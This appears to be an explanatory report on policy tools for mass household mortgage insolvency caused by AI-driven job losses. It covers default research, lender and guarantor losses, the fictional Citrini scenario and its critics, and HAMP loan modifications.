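# Policy instruments for mass household insolvency caused by rapid automation

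## How does lost income turn into household insolvency and bank losses?

A household is insolvent when its assets and expected future income cannot cover its debts. Lenders and bankruptcy courts normally deal with such households one at a time. That stops working when many households in the same towns become insolvent together, because their homes go up for sale at once, prices fall, and the losses can cause lenders to fail too. Governments faced widespread mortgage or bank distress in the United States in the 1930s, in Sweden in the early 1990s and in much of the rich world after 2008. They paused payments, rewrote or cancelled loans, replaced lost wages, bought bad loans from banks and sometimes took over the banks. If AI took over the work of well-paid office staff within a few years, the problem could return among borrowers whom lenders had rated as safe, many of whom might never earn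 their old salaries again.

The reference household, used here as an example, owes $400,000 at a fixed 6% over 30 years on a home it bought for $500,000, and pays about $2,398 a month. Its income then falls from $180,000 to $45,000 a year. The wider effects depend on how many other households lose income and for how long, and three illustrative cases cover the range. In the temporary shock, 5% of mortgage borrowers lose their income for up to two years and then recover it. In the permanent shock, 10% of borrowers, mostly prime (those with high credit scores, steady pay and a large deposit), lose at least half their income for good. In the continuing shock, the affected share rises for a decade while house prices in exposed cities and wage tax receipts fall.

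### From the lost job to the missed payment

The mortgage payment takes 16% of the household's gross income before the job loss and 64% afterwards. The household still receives $3,750 a month, which leaves $1,352 after the payment. Loewenstein, Willen and colleagues (2025), in *Is There a Puzzle in Underwater Mortgage Default?*, assume annual property tax of 1.5% and upkeep of 1% of a home's value, which for this house comes to about $1,040 a month. The remaining $310 or so has to cover income tax, food, a car and everything else. That is too little to support a family, so the household starts spending its savings almost immediately.

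Those savings are usually small. *Can't Pay or Won't Pay?* (Gerardi, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2015) reports that in a national household survey from 2009 and 2011, the median mortgage borrower held about $5,000 in cash and bank deposits, and the mean was about $20,000. For the reference household, $5,000 covers two payments and $20,000 covers eight. *Falling Behind* (Farrell, Bhagat and Zhao, 2018) tracked the accounts of Chase customers who went on to default. Customers with less than $794 in the bank cut their mortgage payments in the same month that their income fell, and were in default three months after the first drop. Those with more than $794 had an income drop of about the same size but took eight months to default. A high income did not help much. In the top quarter of earners, whose incomes averaged above $110,000 when they took out the loan, payments began to fall one or two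 months after income did, just as in the bottom quarter.

A later JPMorgan Chase Institute study, reported by WhichMortgage.ca, found a similar pattern. Among borrowers whose remaining savings after buying their home covered less than three months of mortgage payments, 1.8% defaulted within three years, compared with 0.3% of those with three to four months.

A household that is late on a mortgage payment is delinquent. Researchers usually treat default, a lasting failure to pay, as starting at the second or third missed payment. If the household does not catch up and the lender offers no new terms, the lender can foreclose, meaning it seizes and sells the home.

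With $100,000 of equity in its house, the reference household should be able to sell before foreclosure. Many owners in this position don't, though economists long assumed that they nearly always would. Finding a buyer takes time, and a bank will rarely lend against the house to someone who has just lost a salary. *What Triggers Mortgage Default?* (Low, 2022) matched a survey of borrowers to records covering 5% of American first mortgages. It found that only 52% of the owners who went through foreclosure between 2015 and 2017 would have lost money by selling, including those whom selling costs alone would have pushed into a loss. Adding every owner who reported a disaster at a property raises the figure to just 57%.

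### Illiquid, insolvent, underwater

The reference household's solvency depends on whether its income returns and on the price of its house, neither of which it controls.

Suppose the salary comes back after two years. If the household had paid nothing in that time, it would be about $57,600 behind. Repaying that over five years would take $960 a month before interest, or 6% of a $180,000 income, which is unpleasant but manageable. The household was illiquid, meaning it could not pay at the time but could repay in full if the lender waited.

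If the salary never comes back, the household still earns $45,000 after the same two years without payments, but it now owes about $448,000 because interest has added $2,000 a month. It can repay the debt only by selling the house, so the outcome depends heavily on the price. A household has negative equity, or is "underwater", when it owes more than the home would sell for. Because selling has costs, a sale can fail to cover the debt even before the household is underwater. At the 6% selling cost that Loewenstein and colleagues assume, the reference household, before it misses any payments, breaks even at a price of about $425,000, a fall of 15%.

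| Price when sold | Proceeds after 6% selling costs | Set against the $400,000 debt | Lender's loss if a year's interest ($24,000) also goes unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $470,000 | $70,000 left over | None |
| $425,000 | $399,500 | $500 short | $24,500, or 6% of the loan |
| $350,000 | $329,000 | $71,000 short | $95,000, or 24% of the loan |

If the house sells at its old price, a permanent loss of income forces the family to move and costs it $30,000 of its savings in the house, but nobody else loses anything. If it sells for $350,000, the family is in practice insolvent, because repaying the $71,000 shortfall over ten years at 6% would take $788 a month, a fifth of its gross income, on top of rent.

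The household may not have to repay that shortfall. If the loan has recourse, the lender can go to court after the foreclosure sale to pursue the borrower's other assets and wages for the remainder. If it doesn't, the lender gets the house and the debt ends. American states differ on whether lenders have recourse. The household loses its home either way, but on paper it still owes $71,000 if the loan has recourse.

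### Why borrowers stop paying

If people default because they owe more than the house is worth, the remedy is to cut the debt, but if they have run out of money, help with monthly payments should do more and cost less. Economists have argued for forty years about why people default, and there are three theories. Under the strategic default theory, borrowers stop paying because they owe more than the house is worth, whatever their income. Under the cash-flow theory, an event such as job loss, illness or divorce leaves them unable to pay, whatever the house is worth. Under the double-trigger theory, default requires both, because the event leaves borrowers unable to pay and negative equity prevents them from selling the house to clear the debt.

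Mortgage records don't include borrowers' current income, so earlier researchers used rough proxies such as regional unemployment. These proxies understate the role of hardship in default. Estimates of the share of underwater defaults that were strategic, meaning the borrower could have kept paying, ranged from 30% to 70%.

Ganong and Noel (2023), in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, addressed this problem by linking the mortgage records of 3.2 million Chase borrowers to their checking accounts, which gave their monthly income. They studied about 139,000 defaults from 2008 to 2015. About 87,000 of those borrowers were above water, meaning that their homes were worth more than they owed. These borrowers had nothing to gain by walking away from their mortgages, so negative equity did not cause their defaults. Ganong and Noel could therefore use the fall in these borrowers' income before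 default as a benchmark for what real hardship looks like in the data.

The comparison works as follows. In the months around default, above-water defaulters' monthly income was down by 0.928 of a mortgage payment on a year earlier. Underwater defaulters' income was down by 0.871 of a payment. Across all underwater borrowers, most of whom kept paying, it had barely moved (0.009). If every underwater default came from hardship, the second number would match the first. If hardship had nothing to do with it, the second would match the third. The share of underwater defaults for which a bad event was necessary is therefore

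(0.871 − 0.009) ÷ (0.928 − 0.009) ≈ 0.94.

The remaining 6% defaulted because of negative equity alone. To split up the 94%, Ganong and Noel measured how much negative equity adds to the risk by comparing cities where house prices usually swing a lot with cities where they don't. They estimated that being underwater raises the default rate by 43%, so eliminating negative equity would prevent 30% of underwater defaults (1 − 1/1.43). The other 70% are pure cash-flow defaults. Subtracting the 6% from the 30% leaves 24% that needed both triggers.

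The 6% estimate stays small in every year from 2008 to 2015 and in states without recourse, although recourse laws may make little practical difference because lenders seldom pursue borrowers for shortfalls. It rises to 13% among borrowers who missed three payments in a row, and to between 11% and 13% among those who owed more than twice what their house was worth, who made up only 0.5% of defaulters. The 70% estimate is less certain. Another research design, applied to a riskier kind of loan, would put it at 50%. A "life event" here also covers more than job loss. It means anything that makes an above-water owner default, including a decision to stop paying in order to qualify for easier terms.

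Survey evidence links mortgage default to job loss and other financial shocks. Low found that nearly all defaulters reported at least one financial shock, and about a third of them reported one other than a loss of income. Gerardi and colleagues found that 10.1% of households with an unemployed head were in default, compared with 3.0% of those with an employed head. After controls, job loss raised the risk of default about as much as a 56-point rise in the loan-to-value ratio. Two-thirds of defaulters did not have enough liquid savings for a single mortgage payment.

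Gerardi and colleagues used the same survey to identify households that plainly could not pay their mortgage, because the head was unemployed and their savings, minus unsecured debts, were less than one month's payment. Of these, 81% were up to date on their mortgage, as were two-thirds of those who also owed more than their home was worth. So the double trigger of lost income and negative equity does not reliably lead to default. This makes relief harder to design, because most of the money in a broad programme goes to people who would have kept paying somehow, and lenders who know this will offer less relief.

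To explain why borrowers avoid defaulting, Ganong and Noel calculated how painful default would have to be for a standard economic model to match their data. They found it would have to be equivalent to losing 25% of lifetime consumption, around $100,000. That figure has to account for shame, attachment to the home, a damaged credit record and whatever else the model leaves out, and it looks suspiciously large.

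Loewenstein and colleagues have a simpler explanation. Someone who loses a house must rent one, and in the 2008 crash rents hardly fell while house prices collapsed. Earlier models let rents fall along with prices, which made default look more attractive. Their model holds real rents steady and lets defaulters live rent-free for a year, move somewhere smaller and buy again after about seven years. Under these assumptions, it needs a default penalty of only 0.7% of lifetime consumption. They propose a "triple trigger" of lost income, negative equity and the cost of renting compared with owning. Their data support the third trigger, since among borrowers already 90 days behind, a rent decline of 8.5% was associated with a rise of 1.5 percentage points in the chance of foreclosure.

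### When the income does not come back

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who defaulted during or after the 2008 crisis, in a labour market that eventually recovered. Lost income should also trigger default under automation, perhaps more strongly, because the reference household loses monthly income worth 4.7 mortgage payments, while the average defaulter in the Chase data had lost slightly less than one payment's worth.

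Ganong and Noel recommend temporary payment cuts over debt forgiveness if reductions lasting up to a few years would prevent many of the defaults. Chicago Booth, Noel's business school, explains that most of the events that trigger default could resolve themselves within a couple of years. The disappearance of an occupation will not, so the advice may not carry over to automation. Lasting income losses may also make it harder for borrowers to recover from default. Farrell and colleagues found that borrowers who kept falling further behind after default had suffered income drops 73% larger than those who stabilised or caught up, and afterwards their income was about $600 a month below that of the borrowers who recovered.

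The 81% who keep paying are also less reassuring in this light, because the survey recorded their situation at only one point in their unemployment. Presumably many were getting by on a spouse's wage, jobless benefits or help from relatives while they expected to find another job. Some of that support runs out after a year or two, and they would stop expecting another job if their whole occupation were shrinking.

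Falling rents could also lead more owners to default. Loewenstein and colleagues estimate that rents relative to house prices fell by about 30% between 2001 and the 2020s. At their 2001 ratio, a $500,000 house would rent for about $51,000 a year, well above the $41,000 that the reference household spends on its mortgage payment, property tax and upkeep. At the lower ratio, the rent is about $36,000, so the household might be better off leaving and renting. They caution that some owners may stay because they value ownership for other reasons. But when they simulated a permanent 10% fall in rents, default rates rose by up to five percentage points, with the largest increases among the deeply indebted. Rents are likely to fall in a city that permanently loses its best-paid jobs.

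### Who takes the loss

Once the owner's equity is gone, whoever carries the risk on the loan bears the rest of the loss. Suppose first that a bank made the loan and kept it. For every $100 of mortgages, it might have $92 of deposits and other borrowing and $8 of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. Its loss is the share of borrowers who default multiplied by the loss on each defaulted loan. If 10% of borrowers default and house prices have fallen by 15%, the bank loses about 60 cents per $100 of mortgages, or 8% of its capital. If prices have fallen by 30%, it loses $2.40, or 30% of its capital. Lost income mostly determines how many borrowers default, while house prices determine how much the bank loses on each defaulted loan.

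That sum is crude. It ignores the many distressed borrowers who would keep paying, which makes it too high. But people who can't pay a mortgage often can't pay a car loan or a credit card either, and the shops and landlords who depended on their spending owe the bank money too. American accounting rules require banks to record the losses they expect over a loan's whole life, so capital can shrink well before foreclosures begin. A bank that runs short of capital has to raise money from investors or lend less. If its capital runs out, the losses reach its creditors and the deposit insurer.

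In much of Europe, banks keep their mortgages and so bear most of the losses when borrowers default. In the United States, most home loans leave the bank that made them. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that the federal government has controlled since 2008, buy loans, bundle them into securities and guarantee the payments to investors. Ginnie Mae, a government corporation, guarantees securities that lenders build from federally insured or guaranteed loans. Holders of these "agency" securities include banks, the Federal Reserve and foreign investors (Ginnie Mae, *Global Markets Analysis Report*, 2026). When a borrower defaults, these investors still get their money. The guarantor or the federal insurer takes most of the loss, though Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac pass some of theirs on to private investors by contract.

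The reference household's loan is a typical candidate for purchase by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. It is small enough, and because the deposit was 20% they would not normally have required private mortgage insurance. Most of the $95,000 loss in the worst row of the table above would therefore fall on one of these companies before it reached taxpayers. Loans too large for them mostly stay with banks or go into private securities without a government guarantee, where investors take losses in an order fixed in advance. Well-paid professionals in expensive cities owe many of those larger loans, so a shock to office work would also cause losses at banks.

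Mortgage servicers, the firms that collect payments, can also fail before any house is sold or repossessed. They generally have to keep paying investors for a time after borrowers stop paying, and they claim the money back later. Firms that are not banks handled 68.6% of the servicing on agency loans at the end of June 2026, according to Inside Mortgage Finance (2026). Because these firms have no deposits to draw on, a wave of missed payments could leave them short of cash within months, even if they eventually recovered every dollar.

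Giving a bank new capital does not cover loan losses that fall on Fannie Mae, and rescuing either institution does not lower the family's $2,398 payment. Governments have used instruments that act at different points in this chain. A few act at two points, since a public body that buys a loan can also rewrite its terms, as the United States did in the 1930s.

| What it acts on | Instruments | Effect on the reference household if its income never returns |
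|---|---|---|
| The household's income | Jobless benefits, wage top-ups, grants towards the mortgage payment | It can pay for as long as the support lasts |
| The loan | Forbearance (an agreed pause), loan modification, principal reduction, bankruptcy | A pause postpones the problem; a large enough lasting cut in the payment or the debt can end it |
| The loan's owner | Purchase by a public body, such as an asset purchase corporation | None, unless the new owner changes the terms |
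| The lender | Guarantees, new capital, temporary nationalisation | None directly; deposits stay safe and credit keeps flowing |

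## What could an AI-driven income shock do to household debts?

No wave of mortgage defaults caused by AI had appeared in the United States by late 2026. American households owed $19.1 trillion at the end of September, including $13.4 trillion on mortgages, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures reported in *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter* (Derby, 2026). About 5% of the total debt was overdue. That share had risen by 0.3 percentage points in three months, but it was about the same as before the pandemic and far below its level during the financial crisis.

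The Mortgage Bankers Association, a lenders' trade body, measures late payment by the number of loans instead of their dollar value. *MBA: Mortgage Delinquencies Increased in Q3 2026* (McBride, 2026) reproduces its survey for the same quarter, in which 4.42% of home loans were at least one payment late, up from 3.99% a year earlier. Unemployment was 4.1% in October. Delinquency worsened most on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which go mostly to buyers with small deposits or weaker credit. It reached 11.74% on those loans, almost one percentage point higher than a year before. On conventional loans, which have no government insurance, it rose by 0.11 of a percentage point to 2.73%. The five states with the largest increases over the quarter were Wyoming, West Virginia, Louisiana, Arkansas and Kentucky, none of them a centre of software or finance. KSL's *US household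 credit troubles ticked up at end of 2025* describes a similar pattern in the fourth quarter of 2025, with mortgage trouble growing most in low-income areas where the job market was getting worse. If AI were already causing severe financial trouble for well-paid office workers, it should be showing up in conventional loans and in places like Seattle.

The growth in home-equity credit lines does look like a possible early warning. Balances on these lines, which let owners borrow against the part of the house they own outright, grew by $23 billion in the quarter to $481 billion. That was the biggest rise since 2005, according to Kommersant's *Задолженность американцев по кредитным картам достигла рекордных $1,29 трлн* (2026). Families sometimes use these lines to replace lost pay, but owners with old low-rate mortgages also use them to raise cash without refinancing at a higher rate, and the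 total doesn't separate the two groups.

The effect on employment is less clear. Most studies that compare jobs more and less exposed to AI find no clear fall in employment. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) tested how much job loss could have occurred despite such findings. Workers report that generative AI saves them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, so the benchmark was the job loss that would follow if employers cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved. Meng and Chen re-estimated two earlier comparisons, and neither could rule out a loss of that size. In one, the largest response consistent with the data was 0.39 per unit of AI time, just above the benchmark of 0.36. The data are therefore consistent with no job loss and also, on a rough reading, with a loss of around 2% of jobs. The clearest declines are among people in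 their early twenties, for whom one estimate puts the employment gap in exposed occupations at 19%, though Meng and Chen note that similar gaps opened around the recessions of 2001 and 2008.

Two studies that Meng and Chen discuss find slower hiring of young workers across industries and of junior workers within firms. Graduates who haven't found a first job rarely have a mortgage to default on, so slower hiring could continue for years without raising mortgage arrears. Its first effect on housing would be fewer buyers.

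### The Citrini scenario

The best-known account of how an AI-driven income shock could reach the mortgage market is fictional. *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), which most critics know as *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, is a memo that the investment-research firm Citrini Research posted on Substack in February 2026. It looks back from June 2028 on an imagined crisis, and the firm calls it a scenario, not a prediction. It is useful here because it gives a number for almost every step between the lost job and the lender's loss.

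The shock begins when companies replace staff with AI. For example, a firm might cut its annual spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raise its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million, saving $15 million a year. Weak sales do not slow this AI spending, because it replaces wages. Firms under pressure cut more staff and buy more AI, and the people they dismiss spend less, which puts other firms under pressure.

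The dismissed workers then take worse jobs. Citrini Research's example is a product manager who earned $180,000, searched for work for six months and now drives for Uber for $45,000, the same fall in income as the reference household's. Hundreds of thousands of others like her crowd into the same work and push down pay there too. In this scenario, unemployment is 10.2% by June 2028.

In the memo's scenario, spending falls by more than the number of lost jobs would suggest, because the workers who lose them did much of the spending. The memo estimates that the top tenth of earners account for over half of all consumer spending, and that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. Laid-off workers live on their savings at first, which hides the damage for two or three quarters. A recession follows in the first half of 2027, and loans that private funds made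 to software companies start to fail. Life insurers hold many of these loans. Shares crash that November, and by June 2028 they are 38% below their peak.

In the memo, mortgages are the last debts to come under strain. During 2027 owners draw on home-equity lines, retirement accounts and credit cards to keep up their payments. By June 2028 house prices are down from a year earlier by 11% in San Francisco, 9% in Seattle and 8% in Austin, and Fannie Mae reports early missed payments in areas where technology and finance employ more than 40% of workers. These borrowers put 20% down and had credit scores around 780, close to the top of the scale. Delinquencies are still well below 2008 levels, and the memo presents a mortgage crash as a risk for the second half of the year.

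### Which links hold

Economists and traders attacked the memo within days, mostly for its macroeconomics. Their objections damage some links badly and leave others almost untouched.

The scenario's weakest assumption is its speed. Unemployment would have to rise six points in 20 months, from 4.1% in October 2026 to 10.2% by June 2028, a little faster than it rose in 2008 and 2009. Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm, pointed out that job postings for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier and that the share of people using AI daily at work was stable. It expects adoption to follow the S-curve of earlier technologies, slow at first, then fast, then flat. It also expects cost to limit automation, because mass automation would need far more computing power, whose price would rise until some human workers were cheaper. In April its strategist Frank Flight repeated the point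 about scarce computing power in *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026).

AI's capabilities have advanced faster than that comparison with older technologies implies. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) cites estimates that the length of software task leading models can complete was doubling about every four months, down from an earlier estimate of seven. But use at work has grown much more slowly. Meng and Chen put generative AI's share of American working hours at between 4.1% and 6.3% from late 2024 to mid-2026. A collapse on Citrini Research's timetable would require employers to adopt AI far more quickly than they have so far, but the same collapse spread over five or eight years is harder to dismiss.

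The critics' main objection concerns demand. Citrini Research uses the phrase "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates among households. Albrecht (2026) explains in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that there is no such thing, because every dollar of output is by definition somebody's income. If labour's share of GDP drops from 56% to 46%, as it does in the memo, the owners of capital receive the difference and spend or invest it. This argument is correct, and it rules out a world where output booms while every kind of spending collapses. It does not rule out a recession, since output and income can fall together.

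In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman argues that when AI makes something cheaper, its buyers spend the savings elsewhere, which offsets the cuts made by people who lost out. For example, streaming wiped out video rental shops without causing a recession. He allows that if the losers carried a lot of debt, they might have to cut their spending by much more than the winners increased theirs, but he sees no evidence that they have that much debt.

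That exception deserves more attention than Krugman gives it. When the reference household loses its salary, its debt rises from 2.2 to 8.9 times its annual income, even though it borrows nothing more. Whether a group of workers is heavily indebted therefore depends on what they earn next. Even if Krugman is right that total demand holds up, the extra spending goes to other people, and the household still has to find $2,398 every month.

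Albrecht's argument about wages has the same limit. He answers the memo's claim that the spiral has "no natural brake" by saying that prices are the brake. Suppose AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at caring for the sick. In the time the AI takes to do an hour's worth of human care, it could do ten hours' worth of human coding, while a person who provides that care gives up only one hour of coding. It therefore makes sense to leave care to people. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it means that displaced workers will generally have something useful to do. It doesn't determine what the work pays, and Albrecht accepts that wages in those tasks may fall. Lower pay is the problem for mortgage borrowers. The product manager who drives for Uber has useful work, but she earns $45,000 a year from it.

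Citadel Securities and the economist Noah Smith also expect governments to step in. In his Noahpinion post *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, Smith describes two vaguely plausible routes from an AI boom to a crash, but he thinks neither is likely and adds that policymakers know how to deal with a crash. That is fair if the problem is a shortage of spending, but Citrini Research makes a good point that cutting interest rates would not bring back the lost jobs. Borrowers with fixed-rate loans gain from lower rates only by refinancing, and lenders will want proof of income first.

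The link between lost income and mortgage losses is weaker than the memo implies, even on its own numbers. If a house with the reference household's mortgage fell in value by the 11% the memo gives for San Francisco, it would be worth $445,000 and bring in about $418,000 after selling costs, enough to repay the $400,000 debt. If the owner had already missed a year's payments, the sale would leave the lender about $6,000 short. Large losses would require house prices to fall much further or owners to be unable to find buyers. The memo does raise the second possibility, because the usual buyers work in the same industries as the owners and have the same worries.

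### Why the safest borrowers may be the most exposed

Banks hold less capital against loans to borrowers who look safe, such as those with high incomes and stable jobs. Hurlin and Pérignon (2026) argue in *The Safe-Tail Paradox* that these same traits now go with exposure to AI. Lenders' scoring models were trained on data from decades in which lawyers, accountants and programmers nearly always repaid their loans. If AI removes some of those jobs and holds down pay in the rest, credit risk builds up among the borrowers whom the models rank safest, and against whose loans banks hold the least capital.

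Hurlin and Pérignon designed a stress test that works borrower by borrower and applied it to a synthetic loan portfolio calibrated to resemble the French residential mortgage market. They tracked how much capital banks would need in each risk class as AI adoption intensified. The requirement rose six times as much in the safest class as in the riskiest.

Part of the reason could lie in the way capital rules work. Under the international Basel standards, a bank that uses its own risk models calculates the capital for each dollar of home loans as

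K = L × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + √0.15 × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) ÷ √0.85) − p],

where p is the borrower's chance of defaulting in a year, L is the share of the loan that the bank loses on default, and Φ is the normal distribution. The 0.15 reflects how far borrowers tend to default together, and the 0.999 sets the target at a year so bad that only one in a thousand should be worse. Suppose L is 20%. A safe class with a 0.1% chance of default needs about $0.38 of capital per $100 lent, and a risky class with a 2% chance needs $3.13. Now add half a percentage point to both. The safe class needs $1.42 and the risky class $3.58, so the same extra risk raises the requirement by more than twice as many dollars where the bank had set aside least. If the safe borrowers are also more exposed, the gap widens again.

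The sixfold figure comes from a model portfolio. Nobody has yet observed French professionals defaulting because of AI, and the size of the effect depends on how much occupational exposure is assumed to cut incomes. Still, the underlying correlation is plausible, and banks could check it on their own loan books. *How AI creates blind spots in stress tests*, HEC Paris' summary of the pair's op-ed for The Banker, reports their call for such checks, with borrowers' occupations built into the official stress tests.

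Central banks have mostly approached this question indirectly. In a paper for a European Systemic Risk Board workshop, Kerbl (2025) criticised the big institutions' studies of AI and finance for concentrating on how banks and traders use AI and neglecting the damage that could reach lenders through the wider economy. Gambacorta, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, described two cases in slides published by the same board. In the optimistic case, productivity rises with little disruption to jobs and little risk to financial stability. In the other, AI that matches human abilities massively disrupts the labour market and redistributes income and wealth.

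The Bank of England said in July 2026 that its staff would include AI risks in their regular assessments of lenders and markets. Its household figures are reassuring. Mortgage payments took 7.5% of British households' after-tax income at the end of 2025, and 0.9% of mortgages had arrears above 2.5% of the balance. But its household projections test higher energy prices and borrowing costs, under which low earners and people with large debts suffer most. The 7.5% is also an average over all households, so it could stay low even if a minority of well-paid borrowers became unable to pay.

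### How it would differ from 2008

Before 2008, lenders gave mortgages to many people who could not afford them, and defaults climbed as soon as house prices stopped rising. The loans at risk from AI, by contrast, were sound when lenders made them. Trading Economics' *US Household Debt Rises to New Record* quotes a New York Fed economist who attributed the low mortgage delinquency of late 2025 to "ample home equity and tight underwriting standards". Stricter checks at the outset would not help much, because borrowers would be losing salaries that lenders had already verified.

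Home equity mainly protects lenders, because the family's own savings in the house absorb the first part of any fall in its price. It does not always prevent default, since many of the defaulters whom Ganong and Noel studied had equity.

Losses after 2008 were heavy in places that had overbuilt or lent carelessly, whereas AI would hit the cities with the best-paid office jobs. Anderson and Kogler, of the mortgage-analytics firm RiskSpan, looked at $196 billion of securitised American home loans that fall outside the federal "qualified mortgage" standard. They found that the largest job markets, which also hold the most credit, are the most exposed to AI. An investor who owns loans in San Francisco, Seattle and New York may therefore be less diversified than the distance between those cities suggests. RiskSpan sells this kind of analysis. Because Anderson and Kogler assumed shocks as large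 as those of the financial crisis and then moved them to exposed areas, their work helps show where losses would fall but offers little evidence on whether they will happen.

The last difference is that the lost incomes may not return, so a lender who waits, as many could after 2008, might only add interest to the debt.

### Three illustrative shocks

The temporary, permanent and continuing shocks are illustrations with no assigned probabilities, applied to the $13.4 trillion of American mortgages to give a sense of scale. The middle columns assume that the affected borrowers owe average amounts and that a fifth of them fall behind. That share is close to the 19% that Gerardi and colleagues found among mortgage holders with an unemployed head of household and almost no savings.

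| Case | Mortgage debt of those affected | Delinquency rate, from 4.4% today | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary: 5% lose their income for up to two years | $670 billion | 5.4% | Displaced staff return to similar pay; borrowers who fall behind catch up; house prices hold |
| Permanent: 10% lose at least half their income for good | $1.34 trillion | 6.4% | Displaced staff find work at much lower pay; conventional loans go from one missed payment to three |
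| Continuing: the share rises for a decade | More each year | Keeps rising | New occupations join every year; prices in exposed cities fall behind the rest of the country; wage-tax receipts shrink while output grows |

If a tenth of mortgage borrowers permanently lost half their pay, the share of loans in arrears could still be only 6.4%, because most people would be drawing down their savings to keep up their payments. That figure is a lower bound, since fewer of them would keep paying once they knew their old salary was gone.

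Losses vary even more. If every loan looked like the reference household's, a 15% fall in house prices would produce a 6% loss on each defaulted loan. Lenders and guarantors would then lose about $16 billion if a fifth of the permanent group defaulted. If the whole group defaulted and prices fell by 30%, the loss would be around $320 billion. Many owners bought years ago and have more equity than the reference household, which would lower both figures, but professionals in expensive cities owe more than the average borrower, which would raise both.

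The unemployment rate would be a poor guide to which case had arrived. The Mortgage Bankers Association notes that its delinquency rate normally tracks unemployment closely, but a programmer who now drives a taxi counts as employed even if their pay has fallen. Data on what displaced workers earn in their next job, ideally broken down by occupation and city, would be far more informative. Economists who signed a July 2026 statement on transformative AI named large-scale job displacement as a risk and asked for better ways to see it coming (Fortune, 2026).

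A temporary shock could also become permanent. At a panel covered in Harvard Gazette's *Economists weigh consequences of war, tariffs, AI* (2026), the economist Gita Gopinath warned that a recession in the next few years could bring much larger job losses than the one after 2008, because AI threatens more jobs. Firms automated work after that crisis instead of rehiring, and they could do so again on a larger scale. At first, the workers they laid off would look like people who had lost their jobs in an ordinary recession, and lenders would have to decide how to treat them months before anyone knew whether those jobs were coming back.

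## Does it help more to cut the monthly payment or the debt?

A lender that wants to avoid foreclosure can lower the household's monthly payment or its debt. The United States tried both in the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP), which ran from 2009 to 2016 and changed the terms of 1.7 million mortgages. Economists who used its rules to compare the two approaches found fairly clear evidence that, for the borrowers they studied, lower payments prevented defaults, while smaller debts with the same payments did not. The reference household is a harder case if its salary never returns, because a payment cut that lasts for the whole loan costs the lender as much as cancelling nearly half the debt.

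### How HAMP changed a loan

HAMP was open to owners who lived in the home, owed no more than $729,750, faced financial hardship and spent more than 31% of their gross income on the mortgage. The servicer had to follow a fixed series of steps until the payment fell to 31% of income. Training slides from Making Home Affordable (2012), the Treasury's umbrella programme for mortgage relief, set out the order. Servicers first added any unpaid interest to the balance, then cut the interest rate to as little as 2%. If the payment was still too high, they spread repayment over as many as 40 years. As a last resort, they deferred part of the principal, which the borrower owed without interest as a single sum at the end of the loan.

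The reference household earns $3,750 a month, and 31% of that is about $1,162. Suppose the household applies before missing any payments, so there is no unpaid interest to add.

| Step | Monthly payment | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Original loan, 6% over 30 years | $2,398 | 64% |
| Cut the rate to 2% | $1,478 | 39% |
| Extend the term to 40 years | $1,211 | 32% |
| Defer about $16,000 of principal | $1,162 | 31% |

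The table leaves out two of HAMP's rules. The first is that, from the start, the 31% had to cover property tax and insurance as well as the loan (Treasury 2009). Property tax at 1.5% of the value of a $500,000 home is $625 a month, which leaves $537 for the lender. At 2% over 40 years, $537 a month repays only about $177,000, so the servicer would have to defer the other $223,000.

Under the second rule, the 2% rate lasted only five years, then rose gradually to the market rate. If the market rate were 6%, the household's payment would rise to nearly $2,000, more than half its income. That schedule suits a family that finds a good job again within five years.

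### The lender's test

HAMP did not force lenders to accept a loss. Before offering new terms, the servicer estimated whether the lender would do better by changing the loan or by leaving it alone. FHFA, the federal regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, explains that servicers had to modify a loan when the estimate favoured modification. Let p be the chance that the loan ends in foreclosure if nobody changes it, and q the chance if the servicer modifies it. In simplified form, the two sides of the test are:

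Unchanged loan = (1 − p) × value of the old payments + p × foreclosure proceeds

Modified loan = (1 − q) × value of the new payments + q × foreclosure proceeds + subsidy

A dollar that arrives in 2050 is worth less than a dollar today, so the servicer discounts future payments at an annual rate. At a 6% discount rate, the reference household's original payments are worth the $400,000 it owes. If house prices have fallen by 20%, the home would sell for $400,000. If foreclosure loses a quarter of that to legal fees, upkeep, delay and a below-market sale price, the lender would recover about $300,000.

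In the temporary shock, the salary returns after two years. Charging $1,162 a month for those two years and forgiving the difference would cost the lender about $28,000 in today's money, leaving it with a loan worth $372,000. If the household then pays on schedule, the lender gains from the cut as long as the chance of foreclosure without it was above 28%. If the lender instead adds the missed sums to the balance with interest, it only has to wait longer for its money. But many struggling borrowers would keep paying anyway, and for them the chance of foreclosure is small, so the lender forgives money it would probably have received.

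### Two natural experiments

In 2010 the Treasury added a second version of HAMP, in response to economists who thought that debts, and not just payments, were causing defaults. The servicer first cancelled principal until either the payment reached 31% of income or the loan fell to 115% of the home's value. If the payment was still too high, it then used the ordinary steps. About 241,000 borrowers received this version, and the government paid lenders an extra $21,000 on average for each one. These borrowers had $67,000 more debt cancelled than similar borrowers in the ordinary version, but their monthly payments were the same for the first five years.

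This let Ganong and Noel (2018), in *Liquidity vs. Wealth in Household Debt Obligations*, measure the effect of a smaller debt by itself. Lenders had chosen whose debt to cancel, so comparing everyone in the two groups would have been misleading. Ganong and Noel instead used the lender's test, which servicers ran on both versions. Where cancelling principal came out slightly ahead, the share of borrowers who received a cancellation jumped by 41 percentage points. They compared borrowers just on either side of that line, who were otherwise alike.

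Borrowers just past the cutoff received an average of $30,000 more in forgiveness, equal to 11% of the home's value. Ganong and Noel counted borrowers as in default if they fell 90 days behind within about three years. The extra forgiveness changed the default rate by less than one percentage point, and the data rule out a fall of more than five points. The Treasury's model had predicted a fall of 6.6 points.

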